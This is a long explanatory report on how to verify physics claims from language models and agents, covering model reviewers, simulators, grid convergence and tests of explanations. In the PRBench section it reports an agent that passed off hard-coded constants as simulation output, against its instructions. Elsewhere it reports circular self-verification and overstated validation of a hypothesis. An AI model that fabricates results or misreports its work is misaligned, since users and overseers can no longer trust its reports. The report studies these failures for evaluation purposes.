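Comparing the weaker version's 10 false certificates in 15 trials with the safer version's 0 in 80 makes the difference look somewhat larger than it was. Fifty of the 80 trials used the full set of impossible goals, on which the weaker version issued only 3 false certificates in 50. In the astrophysics trials alone, the weaker version issued 19 in 45 and the safer one issued none in 45. The main argument for the safer version is its design, which gives the model no way to write the number under test, and the trials mostly confirm that the code works as intended.

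For the filters and chirp masses, a short program with no language model met all 14 targets that Vyas and Stoev tried. The language model was useful for interpreting requests in ordinary language, and it may help more where no simple formula leads from the goal to a design. The researchers wrote all the goals themselves, so success rates might differ for other people's goals.

A certificate covers only the equations in the code. A drug particle could satisfy those equations and still clump in the laboratory, because they leave out some of the forces that water exerts. And if a programmer had mistakenly included a factor of one half in the spring formula, the program would certify the wrong period, 0.674 seconds, every time and reject the correct one.

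Similarly, in Nusrat's benchmark, a second program reproduced the reference answers almost exactly on 60,000 questions, but both programs followed the same written specification. After the tests, Nusrat read the official radiation shielding report that one set of questions was supposed to follow, and found that the questions misstated one of its rules and left another choice open. Four of the nine rejected answers from the four best models had followed the report.

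### Asking a model to review the claim

Asking a chatbot whether a claim is right is a weaker check than using an equation, though much quicker, because the verdict is also generated text and the chatbot may have learned the same mistake as the model that made the claim. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites an analysis of over 350 models. On one of its leaderboards, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models overlapped more.

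Models have particular trouble catching their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical image questions without knowing which model had written them, and each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the other models. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models fail to correct some mistakes in their own output but correct the same mistakes when they come from someone else.

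In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy improves when a model reviews answers and only the accepted ones are kept. If 60% of all the answers are right, but 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points. Across 37 models, all now old, the gain was smallest when a model reviewed its own answers and largest when the reviewer came from a different model family. Among subjects, the gain was largest in mathematics and logic.

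The best current models are much better reviewers. In Nusrat's tests, five of the 12 models caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of correct calculations. However, most of the planted errors were large. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) recommends testing reviewers with errors that are algebraically consistent but physically wrong, since simple algebra can expose a flipped sign.

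Nusrat also ran a smaller test with an error of this subtler kind. If hospital staff calibrate a radiation beam at one distance from its source and treat the patient at another, the calculation needs a correction. Leaving it out changes the machine setting by 3% to 6.5%, but the rest of the arithmetic still looks right. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon caught the omission every time. Claude Opus 5.5 caught it in all 20 full worksheets. When it saw only the final results, it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong ones, though it had included the correction in all 20 of its own calculations.

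Other models did much worse. GPT-6 Luna included the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but still accepted 16 of the 20 faulty worksheets. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never included it. When it saw only the results, it accepted all 20 wrong ones and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones, so following its advice would have introduced the error almost every time. The tests used 20 versions of one calculation that Nusrat chose after seeing models miss the error, so the results don't show how common such failures are.

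False alarms can also outnumber real ones, because most calculations that reach a reviewer are right. In the main test, when GPT-6 Luna saw only results, it caught 95% of the errors and flagged 12% of the correct answers. At those rates, if 10 calculations in 1,000 were wrong, it would flag nine or ten of them and about 119 correct ones.

A second model can still find errors that the first one missed. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that wrote the material, in a fresh session, and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors. Two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one.

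Eggsyntax suggests asking a model that has not seen the idea before to review it, with the model's memory turned off and without mentioning whose idea it is. The person should decide how much weight to give the review before reading it. If the review is critical, they should not take it back to the original chatbot, which may well persuade them that the criticism is wrong.

A review is most useful when it contains something a person can check. A person learns little from a model's reply that the spring formula is correct. If the reply instead suggests trying the formula with no load, the person can compare 4.44 with 4 without having to trust the model.

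## Running a claim in a simulator

The energy calculation for the spring was short because the spring is uniform and stretches almost evenly. It would be much harder if the wire were thicker at one end or the coils touched on the way up, and nobody has a formula for the path of a hurricane. A simulator can handle cases like these by dividing the system into small pieces, applying known physical laws to each piece over a short time step, and repeating this until it reaches the moment in question.

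### From a sentence to a run

Testing a claim this way requires a simulator with enough detail for the question, and simulators of the same system can leave out different things. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) used six simulators of COVID-19. The simplest, SIR, sorts people into susceptible, infected and recovered. You can use it to test a claim about how many people catch the disease, but not one about hospital beds, because it leaves out hospitals. A more detailed one, SEIRHD, adds groups for people who are exposed, in hospital or dead.

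For the spring, a programmer might cut it into N equal pieces and treat each piece as a bead on a massless spring. Each bead has mass m_s/N. A short piece of spring stretches less than the whole spring under the same pull, so each piece has stiffness Nk. If x_i is the distance of bead i from its resting place and a_i is its acceleration, Newton's second law gives:

(m_s/N) a_i = Nk(x_{i−1} − 2x_i + x_{i+1})

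The top of the spring is fixed, so x_0 = 0. The last bead sits at the moving end, together with the load m, and has a spring only above it:

(m + m_s/N) a_N = Nk(x_{N−1} − x_N)

Gravity is left out because it only changes where the beads rest. The program calculates each bead's acceleration, uses it to find the bead's speed and position a fraction of a millisecond later, and repeats the process.

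Next, the programmer translates the claim into inputs. The load (0.2 kg), the spring's mass (0.06 kg) and the stiffness (20 N/m) are already numbers. "Small bounces" might become an initial pull of one centimetre, and "negligible friction" means leaving friction out of the equations. A mistake here produces a correct answer to a different question, as when the pen was modelled as a rod on a hinge.

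The programmer has to write down the predicted output before running the program. For the spring, this is already done, and the claim passes if the average time per bounce is between 0.669 and 0.679 seconds. The programmer can now run the program and compare its output with that range.

### Handing the question to a physics engine

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Mind's Eye*, automated these steps for school physics. They trained a small language model on 200,000 pairs of questions and code, so that it could turn a question into a scene for MuJoCo, a physics engine that simulates moving and colliding objects. If one ball in the question was heavier than another, the code gave them masses of 10 and 1. MuJoCo ran the scene, a program put the outcome into words, and a larger language model received that description as a hint along with the question. Without the hint, GPT-3 answered that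 the heavier of two baseballs would fall faster, but with the hint it answered that they would land together.

The test had 39 kinds of question, with about 100 of each. When GPT-3 had five worked examples in its prompt, the simulator raised its accuracy from 38.2% to 84.2%, a gain of 46.0 points. Without worked examples, the gain was 27.9 points. The paper's abstract presents both gains as averages, but the averages over all six model sizes were 34.2 points with worked examples and 18.4 without.

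These gains are still large, but the hints nearly stated the answers, so the test mostly measured whether a model could use a hint. The answer key also came from MuJoCo. If MuJoCo had been wrong about some kind of collision, the hint and the key would have had the same error, and the scores would still have risen.

Mind's Eye ran the simulator once per question. *SimLM* (Memery, Lapata and Subr, 2023) let a model revise its answer up to five times, using feedback on where the simulated ball landed. The model had to choose a height and speed for a throw so that the ball's third bounce would land within a metre of a target 50 metres away. On flat ground and without worked examples, the feedback cut the average error of Google's PaLM-2 from 34.8 to 24.2 metres. On wavy ground, where a small change in the throw can send the ball backwards, the error hardly changed (32.1 to 31.7 metres), although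 feedback helped more when the model also had examples of earlier successes.

*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) made models design the whole experiment. It tested seven models on 105 MuJoCo scenes, with 26 tools for pushing objects, reading their positions and speeds, and moving time forward. The questions left out numbers the models needed. In one scene, a model had to find the hollow sphere among several by watching them roll. A hollow sphere has its mass farther from the centre, so it is harder to spin and rolls down a slope with about 84% of a solid sphere's acceleration. Other scenes required a series of trials, such as tilting a ramp, seeing whether a block slid and using the result to choose the next angle.

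The models' overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 67%. They got up to 80% right on questions that involved one concept and no exact number, but most scored below 30% on the hardest category of one-concept questions. Chan and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to procedural problems, with models submitting answers too early, exploring inefficiently or not consistently using what the simulator returned. The agents in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues had similar problems. The grading was fairly generous for a test of exact measurement, since it allowed a 5% error in numerical answers.

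### Testing a claim about a material

School physics problems describe their objects, but a claim about a new material may give only a chemical formula and a property. A simulator needs the position of every atom. *PHYVER* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, ACL 2026) presents a system that tries to supply the missing details.

PhyVer starts with a sentence such as "Al₂₀Zn₈₀ at 870 K is a solid at equilibrium and a semiconductor". A language model extracts the material, the conditions and the claimed properties from it. A second model proposes a three-dimensional arrangement of atoms. This arrangement may be physically impossible, with atoms much too close together, so the system repeatedly heats and cools it in a fast approximate simulation until the atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement. The system then applies density functional theory, a slower method that calculates a material's energy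 and electrical properties from quantum mechanics. A language model compares the results with the claim and gives one of five verdicts, from true to false.

Chen and colleagues compared these verdicts with experts' ratings on the same five-point scale, which runs from −2 to 2. GPT-5.1 working from text alone was off by 1.54 points on average and came within one point of the experts 50% of the time. With the simulations, the average error fell to 1.20 points and the share within one point rose to 70%. This is a useful improvement, but 1.20 points is still a large error on this scale, and the verdicts were checked against expert opinion rather than measurements of the materials.

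The simulation may also test only part of the claim. PhyVer's final structure has settled at absolute zero, so its energy alone can't show whether the alloy is solid at 870 K.

One of the paper's case studies has a more basic problem. The claim was that phosphorus atoms squeezed between the atoms of a silicon crystal are unstable compared with phosphorus atoms that replace silicon atoms. Testing this requires simulating both arrangements, but PhyVer simulated only the first, using eight silicon atoms and one phosphorus atom. It found strong forces on the atoms and rated the claim as probably false, even though strong forces would be expected if the arrangement were unstable. The experts had also rated the claim false, so the paper counts this as a match. Their rating is surprising, since the phosphorus that manufacturers add to silicon normally replaces silicon atoms. Chen and colleagues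 note that the second structure was missing, and PhyVer displays its intermediate results so that users can notice such gaps.

### Three beads or a hundred

A simulation can also go wrong when its inputs are right. Suppose the programmer runs the spring with three beads and gets a period of 0.676 seconds, then checks the result with four and gets 0.672 seconds. Both results are within the tolerance, and the model's prediction of 0.674 seconds is between them, so the programmer might stop there and accept the false claim.

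| Beads | Simulated period | Share of the spring's mass that in effect moves with the load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.716 s | 100% |
| 2 | 0.685 s | 62.5% |
| 3 | 0.676 s | 51.9% |
| 4 | 0.672 s | 46.9% |
| 10 | 0.664 s | 38.5% |
| 20 | 0.662 s | 35.9% |
| 100 | 0.660 s | 33.8% |

The last column explains the coincidence. Each bead puts the mass of its piece of the spring at that piece's lower end, which moves the most, so the program exaggerates the effect of the spring's mass. If we repeat the earlier energy calculation with N beads, the share is (N + 1)(2N + 1)/(6N²). It starts at 1 for a single bead and falls towards the correct value of one third, passing the false value of one half between three and four beads.

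Programmers usually guard against this error by making the grid finer until the answer stops changing by an amount that matters. Going from 10 beads to 20 lowers the period from 0.6642 to 0.6618 seconds, and the remaining error roughly halves each time the number of beads doubles. The programmer can use this pattern to estimate the result for infinitely many beads: 2 × 0.6618 − 0.6642 = 0.6594 seconds, close to the true value of 0.6595. Changing the layout would also have exposed the problem, because three beads give 0.659 seconds when each bead is in the middle of its piece instead of at the end.

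Finer grids can take a lot of computation, partly because they often need shorter time steps. With a common method of updating the beads, a hundred-bead program needs steps shorter than about 0.00055 seconds. With longer steps, the calculated positions grow without limit, even though the equations are correct.

Code verification also uses problems with exact solutions. A spring with no load, for example, has an exact period of 4√(m_s/k). The three-bead program gives 4.71√(m_s/k), which is 18% too long, while the hundred-bead program gives 4.02√(m_s/k). Other tests would not reveal this error, because every version passes the test with a massless spring and the three-bead spring conserves energy as well as the hundred-bead one.

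Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, checked a heat-flow program before using it to test agents. It matched exact solutions to within 1%, conserved energy to about one part in a billion, and its errors shrank at the rate theory predicts when they made the time and space steps smaller. They also confirmed that bad settings caused errors. With one method and a large time step, the calculated temperature swung by more than one degree for purely numerical reasons.

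### Comparing the simulator with the world

The hundred-bead program solves its equations well, but those equations describe an ideal spring. A real spring has hooks at its ends and moves through air, and its coils may touch. Finding out whether these differences matter at a precision of 0.005 seconds requires timing real springs. If the tests cover only light springs at small bounces, a good match between the program and the measurements gives little evidence about a heavy spring or one that bounces hard enough for the coils to collide.

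The simulation of two baseballs in Mind's Eye also needs validation, because the question doesn't mention air. The balls land together in a vacuum, as the hint said, but in air the heavier of two balls of the same size lands first because drag slows it less. If one ball has the mass of an ordinary baseball and the other has twice that mass, the heavier one lands roughly 0.02 seconds earlier after a 20-metre drop. The simulator is accurate enough for someone who only wants to know whether the heavier ball lands much sooner. For someone measuring differences as small as 0.02 seconds, GPT-3's original answer was right, although its explanation would still need checking.

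A simulation with the right equations still needs accurate inputs. Suppose the maker of the spring guarantees its stiffness only to within 5%, so it could be anywhere from 19 to 21 N/m. The correct simulation then gives periods from 0.644 to 0.677 seconds. This range includes both the true prediction for 20 N/m and the false one, so timing the spring wouldn't distinguish them unless someone also measured the stiffness more precisely. Yang and colleagues treat uncertain inputs as probability distributions. Their system runs a simulator many times with different values and can also change the assumptions to see how much they affect the result.

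Another option is to estimate unknown inputs from observed motion. *LLMPhy* (Cherian, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) does this to predict which objects on a tray will stay upright when something hits the tray. A language model first receives a video of a different collision with the same kinds of object. The model estimates properties such as friction and damping, a physics engine simulates the filmed collision, and the model revises its estimates to reduce the difference between the simulation and the video. It then uses the estimates to predict the new collision. This did 6% to 12% better than standard optimisation methods. Testing the estimates on a new collision is important because they could match the filmed one for the wrong reasons.

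### When the model writes the simulator

An agent may have to write its own simulation. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRBench* with 30 published physics papers whose main results came from computation. Each agent received a paper, wrote the code from scratch and tried to reproduce the paper's numbers. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every result, so the graders had code and data to compare with.

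The best agent, running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall. It scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for the code and 21% for the accuracy of the data. The fourth part of the score was whether the agent had produced the requested files. A complete reproduction required more than 90% on all four parts, and no agent achieved one. An agent's correct description of a method is therefore weak evidence that its program carries out that method.

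Some of the mistakes were small. In a simulation of a laser pulse, the agent left out one step that puts data in the right order. This moved the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, outside the period under study, so the output showed almost no light, but the program ran without an error message. In a nuclear physics task, an agent replaced a set of linked equations with a simpler one. The energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, when the tolerance was 0.5 MeV. The total binding energies and the sizes of the nuclei came out reasonably well, so checking only those would have missed the error.

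Other programs settled on a stable but wrong answer. A finer grid may not reveal this error, because a program that solves the wrong equations can still converge smoothly. Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never tested their code on simple cases with known answers or checked intermediate values against known limits.

When a simulation failed, agents sometimes made up the data. In one task, an agent wrote what looked like a full program for a quantum system, but its figures came from decay curves with constants typed into the code. Several were wrong by orders of magnitude. The instructions had forbidden this. The files had the right format, so the problem was hard to see without reading the code.

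Newer models are better at writing simulations, especially when the task is well defined. On *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a set of 50 programs for simulating physics on graphics processors, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got all 50 right. Reconstructing a study from its description is harder. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), Huang, Cao and colleagues asked agents to test 85 claims from materials papers. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 53%. Agents succeeded on 37% to 71% of the claims that came with essential code or data, but most systems succeeded on almost none when they had to reconstruct the work from the paper. One agent reproduced a reported number almost exactly, but calculated it from the wrong subset of the data.

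In October, GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit on *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers several sciences, but passed the 90% mark on only 13 of 93 tasks. It scored 73% for modelling and 53% for validation. These tests use different tasks and scoring, so the results don't form a single trend. But they suggest that newer agents can complete more of the work than those tested in PRBench, and that checking the result remains a weak point.

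The most demanding of these tests is *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 56 problems from physicists' own research, with no paper to follow. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the numbers right in 45.8% of its 168 runs, but only 27.4% of the runs also met the physicists' other essential requirements. The researchers then read all 168 runs by GPT-6 Astra at one setting. They judged that nine of its failures should have been passes and found weak reasoning in 48% of the failed runs.

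A common form of weak reasoning was what You and colleagues call circular self-verification, in which an agent's test depends on the same wrong assumption as its answer. For example, a simulator that treats the load and the spring as a single mass of m + m_s/2 would only confirm the false formula. The agent needs to start from laws that don't include the disputed fraction, as the bead program does.

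### A good fit to the wrong equations

Fitting can also hide a mistake in the equations. Suppose someone uses the false formula to calculate the spring's stiffness from a measured period of 0.6595 seconds. They get 20.9 N/m instead of the true 20 N/m, but the formula matches the measurement perfectly with this wrong value.

Weston and colleagues tested whether agents notice this kind of problem. They gave each agent a simulator of heat flowing through a plate, along with data from an experiment in which a heater warmed the front while the back cooled in air. The agent could design four more experiments, and then had to report three properties, such as how well the plate conducts heat, each with a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value. In some tasks the simulator's default grid or time step was too coarse. In others the simulator left out something that affected the plate, such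 as a glued joint or heat escaping through the sides. The "real" plate was a more detailed simulation, so the researchers knew the true values exactly.

The newer models handled coarse settings well, but most had trouble when the simulator lacked some of the physics. If an agent's 95% ranges are well-calibrated, they should include the true value about 95% of the time. On the 38 tasks with missing physics, Claude Fable 5.2's ranges included it 99% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 94%, and Claude Opus 5.5's only 62%. The rates for three smaller open-weight models were between 20% and 38%. These figures are for the default settings, with three runs per task.

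Testing the agents' predictions would not have revealed the errors. In every run with missing physics, the newer Claude models and Astra predicted a further measurement to within their stated ranges, even though that measurement used more heat for longer than any experiment they could run. A model can predict an outcome correctly from wrong properties, as the false spring formula does with a stiffness of 20.9 N/m.

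One sample conducted heat better as it got hotter, but the simulator used a constant conductivity. The task was to find the conductivity at room temperature, which was 0.70 watts per metre per kelvin. Opus heated the sample strongly in every experiment and reported 1.2 (range 0.80 to 1.75). Astra added gentler experiments, in which the conductivity hardly changed, and reported 0.70 (range 0.68 to 0.72).

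Opus could have found the answer in its own data, because extrapolating its two fits to zero heating gives about 0.71. But it named the missing physics in only 35% of its runs, compared with 66% for Astra and 89% for Fable. Even when Opus named the missing physics, its ranges missed the true value 23% of the time. Astra's ranges missed only 18% of the time even when it failed to name the missing physics, because it had usually chosen experiments in which that physics mattered little.

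Weston and colleagues told the Claude 5.5 models that their ranges might be too narrow, but nothing improved. When they described Astra's method to the models, the estimates moved closer to the truth, but the ranges also narrowed and still missed the true value about as often. More reasoning worked better for these models. At its second-highest setting, Opus wrote about 47,000 tokens per task instead of 3,500, and its ranges contained the true value 97% of the time.

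The study covers only one kind of experiment, and a real laboratory has faults that no simulated plate includes, such as a loose thermometer. Still, a person can use Astra's approach without knowing what a simulator is missing. They can fit the simulator separately to an experiment with gentle heating and one with strong heating. If the plate's conductivity at room temperature seems to depend on how strongly they heated it, the equations are missing something.

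## Testing the explanation under changed conditions

A simulation can confirm a result without confirming the explanation that comes with it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that the 0.2-kilogram load from the earlier example bounces on its spring with a period of 0.660 seconds. The accompanying explanation is that gravity drives the bouncing by pulling the load back down each time it rises. The hundred-bead program gives the same period, which confirms the prediction.

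The explanation is still wrong, because the program gets the same period without gravity. If we ignore the spring's mass and let x be its stretch, the load obeys ma = mg − kx and can rest where x = mg/k. If y is the displacement from that resting point, the equation becomes ma = −ky, which doesn't contain g. Someone who believed the explanation would expect slower bounces on the Moon and none in orbit, and would be wrong both times. Similarly, when a correct mathematical answer rests on an invalid step, reusing the method can give wrong answers.

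*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that differed for each subset of the data.

That model never had to put its law into words. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) had agents experiment on particles in 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws, then submit a written explanation and a program to predict the motion. GPT-5.5 predicted best, while Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score for explanations, 0.61 to GPT-5.5's 0.59. That difference is too small to mean much. A more telling result is that GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving when it could run more than four rounds of experiments, but its explanations did not.

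### Muons, electrons and one nanosecond

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied explanations that a reader could compare with the agent's own data. The agents had to distinguish muons from electrons using the arrival times of light at a single detector in ice. The data came from Geant4, a program that simulates particles passing through matter.

A muon is a particle like the electron, but heavier. At the energy in this study, it crosses the ice in a straight line, moving faster than light does in ice. It therefore gives off Cherenkov light, the optical equivalent of a sonic boom, in a cone at about 42 degrees to its path. Only a short stretch of the path sends this light directly toward the detector, so it arrives in a burst a few nanoseconds long. A faint tail follows, made up of light that scattered in the ice and light from electrons that the muon knocked loose.

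An electron of the same energy sets off a shower of other particles within a few metres. Many of them emit Cherenkov light too, and it reaches the detector over about 10 nanoseconds. A muon should therefore deliver a larger share of its light immediately after the first photon (particle of light). Eulig measures this share within a time window W:

early fraction = photons arriving less than W after the first photon / all photons in the event

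A window of about 1 nanosecond works best here. The agents could run six simulations of 50 events each, with particles passing 10 to 25 metres from the detector. Claude Opus 4.6 made five attempts with each of four prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each made one attempt per prompt, for a total of 28 attempts across the three models.

| Prompt | What the agent received | Right result, wrong mechanism: Claude | Right result, wrong mechanism: Gemini models |
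|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question, with a free choice of distances and method | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| B | The question and a five-step procedure, including a step for challenging its own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| D | Both candidate measures and a false claim that more of the electrons' light arrives early | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
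| All | | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

Eulig counted a result as right if the agent's method separated the particles as claimed when it was rerun on the agent's data at the distances the agent had cited as evidence. Eulig counted a mechanism as wrong if the agent's data contradicted it, or if the agent claimed it held generally after finding support at only one or two distances.

The zero for Claude under prompt B partly reflects the fact that three of those five agents ended up just counting photons and offered no mechanism that could be wrong. Across the study, agents gave a mechanism for the final method in 21 episodes. Eight of these mechanisms were wrong, and seven of those eight accompanied a correct result.

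All five Claude agents that received the formula used it correctly and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where only about four photons arrive. None of the five agents given the open question found a timing measure that worked across the distances. Eulig was the only person who classified the episodes, and the study covers one simulator and three models that have since been replaced by newer ones. It shows that this kind of error happens but does not establish how often.

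### A window that stretches

Three of the Claude agents given the open question realised that early light mattered, but they counted the photons in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own time range instead of in a fixed window. At 10 metres, this gave an average of 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, a clear separation. The agents explained that the electron's compact shower concentrates its light at the start.

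The same events contradict this. With a fixed window of 1 nanosecond, muons score 0.37 and electrons 0.17, so the muons' light is more bunched at the start than the electrons'.

The relative window is misleading because its length depends on when the last photon arrives, which makes the measure depend heavily on the number of photons. At 10 metres, a typical electron event has 114 photons and a typical muon event has 14. With more photons, one is more likely to arrive very late, and a single late photon lengthens the whole range. Suppose the last photon of an electron event arrives 80 nanoseconds after the first. The window is a quarter of that range, or 20 nanoseconds, which is long enough to include nearly all of a 10-nanosecond burst. If a muon event's last photon arrives 20 nanoseconds after the first, its window is only 5 nanoseconds long and misses more of the light.

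At 25 metres both kinds of event have about four photons, and the relative window gives 0.51 for each. In a larger set of simulations, muons even had a slightly higher value at that distance, 0.53 to 0.48. The three agents noticed that the separation faded and limited their claims to shorter distances, but this didn't make their explanation true.

The fixed-window score also depends on the number of photons. The first photon always falls inside the window, so a four-photon event scores at least 0.25. This probably helps explain why the electrons' score rises from 0.17 at 10 metres to about 0.42 at 25 metres. A fairer comparison at 10 metres would keep 14 random photons from each electron event and recalculate both measures. If Eulig's account is right, the electrons' lead on the relative window should shrink, and muons should still score higher on the fixed one.

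### A test in four steps

Eulig proposes a test that needs only the agent's explanation and data from a new condition. For example, in one Gemini 2.5 Flash episode, the agent proposed separating the particles by the spread (standard deviation) of their photon arrival times.

1. Extract the mechanism. The agent said that electron events have a wider spread because showers are broad, and that this holds at every distance.
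2. Derive a prediction with a direction, for a condition that was not part of the original argument. Electrons that have a wider spread at 10 metres should also have one at 20 and 25 metres.
3. Find data for that condition, or run the simulation. This agent already had the data.
4. Score the prediction. Electrons had the wider spread at 10 metres, 5.68 nanoseconds to 4.73. Muons had it at 20 metres (10.25 to 9.10) and at 25 metres (8.84 to 6.61). The prediction failed, so a person should review the claim before anyone relies on it.

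Writing down the predicted direction of a change before the test is especially important for an explanation, because a vague one can be made to fit almost any result. In *TianJi*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents run a weather simulator to test whether dry soil strengthens the gust front of a squall line, the edge of the cold air that a line of thunderstorms pushes ahead of it. Under the hypothesis, the squall line would also move faster and last longer. With drier soil, the cold air was 1.21 degrees cooler than its surroundings instead of 1.52, and the squall line broke up. The paper nevertheless says that the results "strongly validate" the hypothesis, on the grounds that drier air offers the gust front less resistance.

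The same system did better with the hypothesis that a sea 2 °C warmer would push a typhoon's track well to the north. In the simulation, the track after landfall ran up to 0.34 degrees further south, so the system rejected the hypothesis.

The most useful new condition is one where rival explanations predict different results. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let agents explore simulated rooms with altered physics. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been swapping colours, or each might have been flipping between red and blue on its own. More collisions between a red ball and a blue one could not distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same result. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, which should stay red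 if balls swap colours and turn blue if each one flips. They stayed red, as the swapping explanation predicts.

A failed prediction is evidence against a mechanism, but a successful prediction doesn't prove the mechanism is right. For example, the gravity explanation of the spring could pass any number of tests on Earth if none of them changed the strength of gravity.

Eulig's record of catching all seven wrong mechanisms is also weaker than it sounds. The four-step test caught only four. Eulig caught the other three, the stretching windows, by recalculating the results with the fixed window, which requires already knowing a good measure. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so their success on these cases doesn't show how well they would work on new ones.

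Even among the four, one depended on size, not direction. A Claude agent claimed that the geometry of the muon's track spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own data at 10 metres showed a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons. Muons did have the wider spread, so a test of direction alone would have passed the claim. The prediction should include a size whenever the explanation gives one. (The same agent had just used its data to reject the false claim in its prompt, so it could test somebody else's claim and still miss the problem with its own.)

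Chance partly explains another of the four. A Gemini 2.5 Flash agent predicted that muons have the wider spread, but its run at 25 metres showed the opposite, with 8.04 nanoseconds for muons against 8.89. When Eulig combined all the runs at that distance, muons had the wider spread. The order was reversed in 5 of 26 individual runs of 50 events. A correct prediction can therefore fail in one small run, so it is worth repeating the run or simulating more events before discarding a mechanism.

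### Switching off the supposed cause

Simulators often let users remove one cause and leave everything else unchanged. Setting the spring's mass to zero shortens the period from 0.660 to 0.628 seconds, so the mass does slow the bouncing. Removing gravity does not change the period. Particle simulations allow the same kind of test. Geant4's *How to Specify Physics Processes* explains how users can turn some physical processes on or off during a run.

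Eulig did something similar after the simulations had finished, by removing the latest 5% of photons from each event. This cut the average muon spread at 10 metres from 7.2 nanoseconds to 2.6 but hardly changed the early fraction. So most of the spread came from a few late photons rather than from the length of the track, which some agents had given as the cause. Running the simulation with light scattering in the ice switched off could show how many of those late photons scattering causes.

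Agents can do this kind of work under supervision. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), Gao, Jiang and colleagues had an agent investigate why a simulated detector shifted a measure of quantum correlations between particles. The agent identified a possible cause in the isolation rule, which discards a muon if there is too much other activity near it, and tested this by bypassing or loosening the rule. In a first sample of 1,000 events, the rule had seemed to shift the measure by 0.661. With 200,000 events and a revised definition, the shift was 0.043 ± 0.019.

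The agent then looked for what made muons fail the rule. It first tested whether nearby jets, which are sprays of particles, were the cause, but 37.5% of the muons had a jet at a distance of exactly zero because the "jet" included the muon itself. It then used the distance to the quarks that start the jets instead. Only 8.6% of the muons closest to a quark passed the rule, compared with 97% to 98% of those far away. The physicists approved changes to the main analysis and judged what the results meant, so this is evidence only of what an agent can do under supervision.

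Switching on a proposed mechanism in a simulation may also barely change the outcome it is meant to explain. In *TianJi-Environ*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe agents that tested whether soot worsens winter smog by absorbing sunlight and warming the air above, which would trap pollution near the ground. The agents ran a weather and chemistry model four times, with the effect of airborne particles on sunlight switched on or off and with normal or extra soot. Switching the effect on cut the sunlight reaching the ground by 4.63% but raised fine-particle pollution by only about 0.002 micrograms per cubic metre.

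The runs with extra soot were almost identical to those with normal soot, so the extra soot had apparently never taken effect in the model. The system correctly reported that the mechanism remained untested, although the lack of change looked like strong evidence against it. Before interpreting a result of "no change", a person should confirm that the switch altered something it had to alter, in this case the amount of soot in the air. A real cause can also make no difference when switched off, because another cause is enough to produce the same result.

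### Cases where nothing should happen

A person can test an explanation by running the same analysis on a case where the explanation predicts no effect. If the analysis finds an effect there too, the effects it finds elsewhere are not evidence for the explanation. For the particle task, they could simulate two batches of muons, label one batch "electrons" and ask the agent to separate them. If the agent reports a reliable method, the method is picking up chance differences.

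Yang and colleagues included a room with ordinary physics among their altered rooms. Twelve models wrote 36 reports on it, and 13 failed review because they claimed an altered law that didn't exist or explained ordinary physics without enough evidence. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a grey floor tile had less friction because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. The tile was only decoration, and the ball was already moving before each push. Starting the ball from rest would have made the comparison fair. None of GPT-6 Astra's reports on this room failed.

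The same thing happens when agents analyse data. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), agents sometimes gave a strong "yes" on data built to contain no real effect. One concluded that people with children were less likely to have affairs and rated its answer 80 on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that a no-effect case has to go through the whole analysis, including any choice among methods. Suppose an agent tries 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and reports the best one. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Someone who ran the no-effect case with only the reported measure would see false alarms 5% of the time and greatly overrate the result.

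### When a correct output is enough

Eulig accepts the objection that a method that works is useful whatever the reason, as long as people use it under the conditions in which they tested it. If every particle passed 10 metres from the detector, the stretching window would help separate electrons from muons, and correcting the agents' explanation wouldn't change any decision. Having an expert check every explanation in full would also be expensive.

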